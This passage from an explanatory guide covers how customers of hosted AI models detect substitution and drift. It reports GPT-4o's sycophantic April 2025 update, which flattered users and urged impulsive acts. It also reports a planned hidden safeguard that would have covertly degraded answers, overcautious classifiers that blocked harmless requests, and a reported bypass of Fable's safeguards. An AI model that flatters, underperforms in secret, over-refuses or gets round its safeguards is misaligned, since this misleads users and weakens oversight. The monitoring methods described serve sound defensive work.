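A zero-knowledge proof could give similar assurance without special hardware. The host first commits to a set of weights, for example by publishing a hash. With each answer, the host supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Proving a model's prediction takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million weights, about a thousandth as many as a 70-billion-weight language model has. Researchers have since built proof systems specifically for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the extra computing as substantial. Attestation is the more realistic option for product descriptions that cost a fraction of a cent each.

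### Image endpoints

An advertising agency that buys pictures from a hosted model can't use these text tests, because they compare tokens. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) describes a test for images based on the faint traces a generator leaves in the pixels. While the provider is still cooperating, an auditor collects 100,000 images from the agreed model and trains a neural network on small square patches of them. The auditor uses another 10,000 images to set a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, and can then check any later image by averaging the scores of its most suspicious patches.

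Because the test works on single images, a host can't hide a few substitutes among many genuine pictures. If the host sent 10% of requests to another model and the test recognised every substitute, it would flag about 11 of 100 pictures, compared with one for an honest host. In practice, the test misses some substitutes, but it detected swaps more reliably than the methods Yao and Juarez compared it with.

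The main drawback for a customer is preparing the 110,000 images, which would cost $4,400 at a hypothetical 4 cents each. A new model version would require a new set. The agency also has to test the files in the form it receives them, because the method treats resizing or compression as a change unless the original images went through the same step. A watermark can't replace such a test, because a provider that controls the watermark can add it to pictures from any model.

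Other researchers look for prompts that only one model handles in a particular way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, use prompts on the border between two concepts, such as a corgi and a bagel. The genuine model sometimes draws one and sometimes the other, while other models draw the same thing every time. An auditor generates ten images and calculates

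*C* = |2*r* − 1|

where *r* is the share of images that depart from the original concept. An even split gives 0 and a consistent result gives 1, so a low score points to the genuine model. Finding such a prompt requires the model's weights, so for a closed model the agency would need the developer's help. The researchers tested the method only on five older open models, including Stable Diffusion XL. *VerifyPrompt* (2024) proposes a way to search for revealing prompts through the model's public interface alone.

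For video, *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) simulated audits of 30 clips in which 5%, 10% or 20% came from a substitute model. At 20%, adding one check to the audit raised the share flagged for review by almost 100 percentage points for two of the six pairs of models and made no difference for the other four.

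## Drift under an unchanged name: GPT-4o, Claude and OpenAI's fingerprints

A retailer that buys a closed model directly from its developer has no trusted copy to compare it with, so it can't use most of the tests in the previous section. It also has less reason to fear substitution, and drift is the more likely problem. The best-documented cases came from mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic, not attacks, and both companies published accounts of them.

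### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. The model was still called GPT-4o, and OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

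OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on good example answers. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

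Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal from user ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

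The combined update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests included thumbs-up ratings among their measures, so this one probably favoured the same agreeable answers as the training had.

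Experienced employees also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these few subjective opinions against the update's good metrics, released it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, a regular user could therefore have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

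OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, announce even subtle updates, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

Both accounts are about ChatGPT, and neither reports a change to the dated GPT-4o snapshots sold to businesses. But a similar change could affect a retailer that uses a model to review its copywriters' drafts. If a more agreeable version rejected 2% of drafts instead of 6%, the retailer might conclude that its copywriters had improved.

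### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Claude's answers became intermittently worse in August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes this entirely to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Start | Models | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers | Fix released from 4 September |
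| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Most probable token sometimes missing | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for long inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers unintentionally increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so the fault affected some users much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

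The cloud platforms had far fewer errors of this kind. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A retailer generating 10,000 texts a day would have had about 80 affected each day at the initial rate on Anthropic's own service, 18 a day at Bedrock's peak rate, and less than one every three weeks on Vertex AI. An editor who read 50 of the day's texts from Anthropic's service would have had a 33% chance of seeing an affected one, and might not have noticed anything wrong with it.

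The second fault was easier to see. A change meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so a Thai greeting could appear in an English answer. The fault affected only Anthropic's own service. The retailer can catch this kind of error with a simple check that rejects text containing unexpected characters, and Anthropic has added a similar check to its release process.

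The third fault was in sampling. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the software compares token probabilities across many chips to find the highest. On TPUs, Google's AI chips, some of these calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. They sometimes produced different most probable tokens, and the most probable token could drop out of the list. Anthropic had found a case of this in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. That bug was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

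If "kettle" drops out in the earlier kettle example, the probability of "steel" rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and that of "jug" from 0.1 to 0.25. The text will probably continue with "steel", which is a good description of a steel kettle. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic also relied too heavily on benchmarks, whose scores vary by chance. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to load balancing. The token bug could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

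Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It warned that a few customers might benefit from readjusting top_p after the change, so the fix itself could cause a little drift.

A provider may also say a problem is over before the fix is fully in place. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. According to the postmortem, Anthropic finished rolling out the routing fix to its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September, and to Bedrock by 18 September. A retailer rechecking its affected texts would have needed the later dates.

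### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained about Claude Code again in 2026, for about six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This time Anthropic found the cause in the product built around the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
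- On 26 March it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. It removed the line on 20 April.

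Anthropic had told users about the lower default through a message in the program, but many still experienced it as a decline in the model. The deletion bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

The third change is the most useful example for anyone who writes system prompts. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that the line had lowered performance by 3%. The retailer's own instruction to write 80 words could also have side effects. For example, a shorter limit might make the model leave out a safety warning, and checking the text's length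 would not reveal that.

None of this affected businesses that called the models directly through Anthropic's API. An agency whose staff write in a ready-made application is more exposed, because the application's maker chooses the default settings and hidden instructions.

### Changed format or lost ability?

The argument over whether hosted models get worse goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March version wrote out its reasoning as instructed, but the June version usually just answered "No". Both June versions also made more formatting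 mistakes in code.

Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, objected that the tests measured GPT-4's behaviour in response to particular prompts. A model can keep an ability without displaying it. In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 added ordinary text around its code. Chen and colleagues checked only whether the whole answer would run as a program, so an answer with correct code could fail.

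The critics also found that the first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 non-prime numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". The apparent collapse in accuracy was therefore mostly a change in which answer the model guessed.

The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 other numbers. In that test the June model classified almost every number as non-prime, as the critics had found, but the March model did much better than chance. The choice of non-primes may explain why this March result differs from the critics'. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy. The critics removed every number with a factor below 30. The March model may have classified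 the easy cases correctly but not the hard ones.

The critics agreed that changes in behaviour can break products. For example, if a new version writes as well as before but begins every answer with "Here is your description:", the retailer's shop pages will include a line that shoppers shouldn't see.

The study compared two snapshots with different dates in their names, so it did not show drift behind a fixed snapshot. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct case, a 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, which OpenAI could point at newer versions. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

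Kaplan argues that such comparisons need a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how large a difference chance alone produces. Reports of these comparisons should also give the smallest change they could have detected. If a brand appears in 5% of the retailer's texts and the retailer compares 1,000 texts from each month, chance alone will often produce a difference of a percentage point. The comparison will reliably detect only shifts of about 4 points or more, so finding no change doesn't rule out a smaller one.

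Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. Kaplan deliberately trained a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice. Its answers looked normal with reasoning switched on, even when three-quarters of the training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off its behaviour shifted steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. A retailer that turns reasoning off to save money should test the model with it off.

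### OpenAI's fingerprints

Customers could skip much of this testing if providers labelled every change. In November 2023, OpenAI began returning such a label, called system_fingerprint, with each answer. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced the answer. OpenAI said its own updates might change the value a few times a year, and that it would also change if customers changed their request settings.

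Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, checked how stable the fingerprints were. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time from one account, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, so that nothing on their side would change the fingerprint.

| Model name | Kind of name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
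|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |

Even the steadiest snapshot had 37 fingerprint values in two months. The values still carried some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. The May and November snapshots shared no values with any other model name.

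A new fingerprint doesn't show that the weights have changed, because the fingerprint also depends on the servers and software that run them. If OpenAI ran one set of weights on ten groups of servers with three software configurations each, that set could have 30 fingerprints. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers. A new fingerprint also doesn't show that the model behaves differently, and Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare the answers returned under different fingerprints.

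An unchanged fingerprint also doesn't guarantee identical output. In OpenAI's 2023 demonstration, five identical requests at temperature 0 with a fixed seed produced four different texts, and all five responses carried the same fingerprint.

OpenAI is phasing the field out, so the retailer should not build a new monitoring system around it. *Chat*, OpenAI's reference documentation for its older interface, marks the field as deprecated, and the newer Responses interface doesn't include it.

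### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis use these results to argue more generally that a test result is useful later only if people can tell which system it describes. A content hash makes this easy for ordinary software because it identifies one exact file, but the name of a hosted model identifies a service whose parts can change.

They define a resolution *r* as a rule that leads from a name *i* to a configuration *s*, which includes the weights, prompts, filters, software and hardware. The name is referentially stable over a context *C* if

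*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

A context can be a period of time, a region, a group of customers or a combination of these. The same name can be stable over a week but not over a year, or stable within Europe but different in the United States.

Suppose the retailer generates 1,000 air purifier descriptions on 1 March and finds no health claims in them. If the model name is stable throughout March, the result also describes the system in use on 20 March. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim "bound". If the name is not stable, the claim is "unbound". It may be true of the system on 1 March, but nobody can find out whether that system is still in use.

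By their definition, a name becomes unstable when it leads to *materially* different configurations. Counting fingerprints can't establish that, because some of the 129 values for one snapshot may reflect differences that never affect the generated text. The data support only the narrower conclusion that customers can't use the fingerprint to tell whether they are getting the system they tested.

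Ristea and Mavroudis see two ways to make model names more reliable. One is attestation, which needs the provider's cooperation. The other is regular testing of the model's behaviour by outsiders, using some public questions that anyone can repeat and some private ones that change over time. A provider could tune a new version to answer the public questions as before, but the private ones might still reveal the change.

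### Tracking log probabilities

Regular testing has to be cheap, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a way to do it for cents a year. Their method needs no trusted copy of the model, because it compares an endpoint with its own past. It works on services that return log probabilities:

1. The customer sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of these.
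2. The customer repeats this, for example every hour. The values fluctuate slightly even if nothing has changed, for the rounding reasons described at the start.
3. Software averages each token's log probability over an earlier period and a later one, and calculates the average gap.

For *n* tokens with earlier averages *aᵢ* and later averages *bᵢ*, the result is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

Suppose an update moves the three probabilities in the kettle example from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. The log probabilities move by 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, so *S* is about 0.07. To test whether that is unusual, the software uses the same shuffling method as Gao and colleagues' test.

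A one-letter request is enough to detect a change because training usually changes all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities even for unrelated requests. If somebody trained a preference for Brand X descaler into the model after monitoring began, the reply to "x" might shift even though the request doesn't mention descaler. Chauvin and colleagues did not test planted preferences, but they give hidden backdoors as one reason to monitor.

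They did test 290 versions of five small open models, altered by extra training, random noise in the weights or the removal of some weights. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on a single example. The table compares it with two older methods. The middle column gives the probability that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

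| Method | Correct ranking | Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra exam questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of texts | 0.670 | $146 |

All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less at each step.

The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They set a strict threshold because they could not know which changes were real, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it made changes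 regularly.

They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which they followed from June to December 2025. Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints for the same snapshot a few months later. The comparison isn't conclusive because the periods don't overlap, but it suggests that many fingerprint changes have little or no effect on the answers.

Log probability tracking requires an endpoint that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did. A provider could also recognise the repeated "x" and give it a consistent answer. The method would miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner.

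### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in services that return only text. It uses "border inputs", which are requests for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. At temperature 0, such a request sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then comes back every time.

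The mathematics is simple for two tokens. Before sampling, the model gives each token a score. If the first token's score is higher by Δ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*))

A tie means Δ = 0 and *p* = 0.5. Suppose an update raises Δ to 0.01. At temperature 1, *p* becomes 0.5025, and detecting the change would take a huge number of answers. At temperature 0.001, *p* becomes 0.99995, so a handful of answers is enough.

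Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this. For two tokens, their measure of signal against random noise reduces to

δ² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *T*²

where δ is how far the update moves the gap between the scores. With a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, and the measure grows without limit as *T* approaches 0. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², so the measure falls to 0 and small changes become impossible to see. An ordinary request is therefore nearly useless for this purpose at low temperature, while a border input is ideal.

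Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round the scores, and varying server traffic adds a little noise. To find border inputs, the researchers sent random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that got different replies. They found at least one border input within 1,000 prompts for 73% of the 131 live endpoints they tested.

To monitor an endpoint, they chose five border inputs and collected 50 replies to each as a baseline. Each later check used only three replies per input. They compared each token's share of the replies with its baseline share using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If two tokens each had a 50% share and one now has 100%, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

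Three replies are so few that an unchanged border input with two perfectly tied tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. The researchers therefore averaged the five distances. On live services, they counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

In laboratory tests on nine small models, the method ranked changed models above unchanged ones with a probability of 0.90. After a single step of fine-tuning, the probability was 0.87. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that used only text would cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

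Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B. The method detected the switch without any knowledge of either model. The other seven have no such confirmation, though two may be related to another redirection in the same changelog.

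### What cheap monitoring would miss

Both methods largely fail on the newest closed models. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't get log probabilities or set a custom temperature, so they can't track the model's scores or make border inputs sensitive. For such a model, the retailer has to compare large sets of finished texts, with a null test to show how much difference chance alone can produce.

Both methods are also better at finding changes that affect every request than faults that affect a few. At the start of the 2025 routing fault, an hourly check of Sonnet 4 would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and one unusual reply would hardly have changed the daily average. When the fault affected 16% of requests, it would have been easier to detect, but users were already complaining by then. Test requests to the API would have missed the change to Claude Code's system prompt,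 because the new line was only in the product.

An alarm also doesn't show the cause, or whether the texts have got better or worse. Either a harmless move to new hardware or a planted slant can trigger one. After an alarm, the retailer should therefore stop publishing automatically for a few hours, generate a fresh batch for its usual products and compare it with texts saved before the alarm. It can do this only if it has kept the old texts with their prompts, settings and dates.

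## Fallback, withdrawal and retirement: replacements the customer is told about

Providers also replace models openly. They may pass a single request to a weaker model, withdraw a model overnight or retire it on a published date. The household goods retailer doesn't need a statistical test to detect these changes, but its software still has to handle them.

### When Fable 5 hands over to Opus

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. Fable has extra classifiers that check for misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and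 the user saw a notice. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously, so they also caught harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to another model the day after launch, though it later stopped doing so. The retailer could have the same problem if it sells drain cleaner, insect spray or protein shakers. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A supplier's safety data sheet for a mould remover could therefore cause a block, even if the retailer asked only for 80 friendly words.

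Anthropic originally planned a safeguard that would make Fable give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing competing language models, without telling the user. Researchers protested, and a day after launch Anthropic said it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Customers would have found the hidden version as hard to detect as a reseller's undisclosed substitution.

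### Refusals through the API

The automatic switch works only in Anthropic's own applications. A business that calls Fable through the API gets a refusal unless it has set up a fallback.

A refusal is easy to miss because the server returns code 200, the web's standard signal that a request worked. The answer may be empty, and the stop_reason field contains "refusal". The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that monitoring based on error rates never detects refusals. If the retailer submits its texts as a batch, each refused item also comes back with the result type "succeeded".

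Customers can name up to three fallback models for the API to try in order when a request is refused. In the newer version of the feature, they can also write "default" and let Anthropic choose. Naming a model keeps the choice with the retailer. The default is convenient but works like an alias, because Anthropic can change its recommendations without any change to the retailer's code.

Either way, the response names the model that answered and lists every attempt. But some software, such as chat applications, receives text piece by piece. If a classifier interrupts Fable halfway through and Opus finishes the text, the opening message still names Fable, so a log that saves only that message would credit the whole text to Fable. If the software waits for the complete answer instead, the API discards Fable's half and Opus starts again.

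Two other rules affect the choice of fallback:

- The request must be valid for every model on the list. If one of them lacks a feature that the request uses, the API rejects the request at the start, including requests that Fable would have answered.
- Only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback. If Fable is overloaded or the server fails, the customer gets an error.

The retailer's template can also cause refusals by itself. If it asks for a "reasoning" field with each description, so that editors can see why the model chose its wording, the classifier against distillation may block the request, whatever the product is. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and advises customers to change the prompt. It also charges for these refusals, although in June it did not charge for any refusal that arrived before any output.

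### The same model on cloud platforms

At launch, the API's built-in retry did not work on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. According to the current documentation, it is available on Anthropic's own API and on a Google Cloud service that Anthropic manages. Customers on other platforms must retry refused requests themselves, using Anthropic's ready-made code or their own. AWS says refusal rates on Fable 5 are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and tells customers to plan for refusals as a normal outcome.

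A retry on Bedrock can earn a credit towards the cost of switching models, but AWS requires customers to redeem it within five minutes. A retailer that collects its refused texts and retries them overnight will lose the credit.

The classifiers can also differ temporarily between platforms. On 6 August, Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier in its applications and on its own platform, with Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry to follow. In the meantime, a description of insect spray that passed the classifier on Anthropic's API might have failed it on Bedrock under the same model name.

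### What changed in Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The figures come from Anthropic's own applications, which people use heavily for programming, so they don't predict the block rate for product descriptions.

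Opus 4.8 still answers blocked cybersecurity requests, while Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Anthropic had already divided requests this way for Fable 5 and 5.1, so a retailer whose blocked requests are mostly about insect spray can no longer assume that Opus 4.8 is the replacement.

Fewer blocks also change which model writes which texts. If Fable 5.1 refused 100 of the retailer's daily texts and 5.2 refuses 45, Fable now writes 55 texts that Opus used to write. Those texts will probably cluster in a few categories, so most of the texts about insect sprays could change style on the same day, even though the average across all 10,000 would hardly move.

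### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch. The directive cited national security and suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

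Customers learned this from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same work, and disagreed that the bypass justified a recall. It apologised for the disruption but gave no date for the models' return.

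The statement named no replacement and said only that Anthropic's other models would stay available, so customers had to move their own requests to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. A fallback setting would not have moved the requests for them, because no classifier had refused any. A retailer that generated 10,000 descriptions a day and had no alternative would have missed about 190,000 by 1 July.

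Tech Policy Press reported that the government first let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Anthropic announced on X that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access returned on 1 July to the Claude API, Claude Code and other platforms Anthropic controls.

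Fable came back with a stricter filter, a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported bypass. Anthropic also announced that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to Opus 4.8, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). Many users nevertheless concluded that Fable itself had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights were the same and that Opus 4.8 was answering the hardest tasks. paddo describes the switching as quiet, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, though users who missed the announcement would have seen only worse results.

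### Retirement dates and automatic upgrades

Retirement normally gives customers much more time. The table shows the providers' terms or practice in 2025. Providers can revise these, so the retailer should take its deadline from the provider's current page for its model.

| Provider | Notice before retirement (2025) | What can move to a new version automatically |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Set for each model; three months for GPT-4.5 Preview | Aliases, such as chat-latest |
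| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Aliases, such as claude-sonnet-4-5 |
| Amazon Bedrock | At least six months | Nothing, if the request names a specific version |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models | Deployments whose upgrade policy allows it |
| Google | Date published in advance, typically a year after a stable model's release | Aliases, such as gemini-flash-latest |

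Customers may get less notice of an upgrade than of a retirement. A retailer whose Microsoft deployment follows the default may have only two weeks to test a new version of an OpenAI model, while one that has turned off automatic upgrades has until the retirement date.

Cloud platforms set their own retirement dates, so a Claude model can become unavailable through Anthropic's API while it still works on Bedrock.

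Pinning a snapshot keeps the weights the same, but the filters can still change and the model can still be withdrawn. Customers who requested claude-fable-5 by name lost access without notice in June, and in July they got the same weights behind a different classifier. A government order can force a provider to withdraw a model without the published notice period.

### What reaches the shop page

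| Event | What the retailer's software receives | Likely result if nobody has prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, no fallback set | Success code, empty or partial text | The length check rejects the text |
| Refusal, fallback set | Text from another model, which the response names | The text is published |
| Withdrawal | No usable answer | Production stops |
| Retirement of a pinned snapshot | An error after the final date | Production stops |
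| Alias or deployment moves | Normal text from a newer model | The text is published |
| A router uses a backup model | Normal text, with the backup's name in the response | The text is published |

The events that stop production are easier to manage because someone notices within hours, and shoppers can still read the kettle descriptions already published. New products may go without a description for a day, but that is a smaller problem than having to replace 10,000 unchecked texts later.

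If text keeps arriving after a model change, the retailer may not notice the change, even though the provider disclosed it. The provider put the model's name in a response field or sent an email about the upgrade, but the quality check reads neither. The software should therefore compare the model named in each response with an approved list and hold any text from a model that isn't on it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, similarly logs both the model requested and the model that answered.

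The retailer should also count refusals and fallback answers separately, as Anthropic advises. If 40 requests were refused and only 25 fallback texts arrived, 15 products have no description. This can happen when the fallback model has reached its own usage limit, because the API then returns the original refusal.

### Choosing a standby

A standby is a replacement model that the retailer has tested before needing it. One standby may not cover every case. Another model from the same developer is the simplest choice for refusals, because the API can switch to it within one request. A model from another developer is safer if the main model is withdrawn. Opus 4.8 remained available in June only because the directive didn't cover it.

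A less powerful model may also be less exposed to government action. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the June withdrawal in practice turned a voluntary scheme into licensing for the most powerful American models. If that is right, those models carry a risk that the retailer doesn't need to take for kettle descriptions. It could always use a cheaper model instead of Fable. It would still need to handle refusals, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have classifiers too.

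An untested standby can fail for ordinary reasons. The retailer's prompt may produce 80 words from Fable but 130 from its replacement, and the length check would then reject almost everything. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, so a request written for another model may need changes first. The retailer also needs about seven answers a minute, around the clock, to produce 10,000 texts a day. If its account with the second developer allows only two a minute, it will get 2,880 a day.

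The remaining problems appear only in the texts. A standby might leave out a safety warning or favour a different brand, and the retailer won't have time to compare a thousand descriptions on the evening of a withdrawal. The retailer should put the standby through the same checks as a new version, save the prompt and settings that passed, and repeat the checks when either model changes. Sending the standby a small share of real requests each week would also show that the account, keys and software still work.

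## Checking a new version before it produces published content

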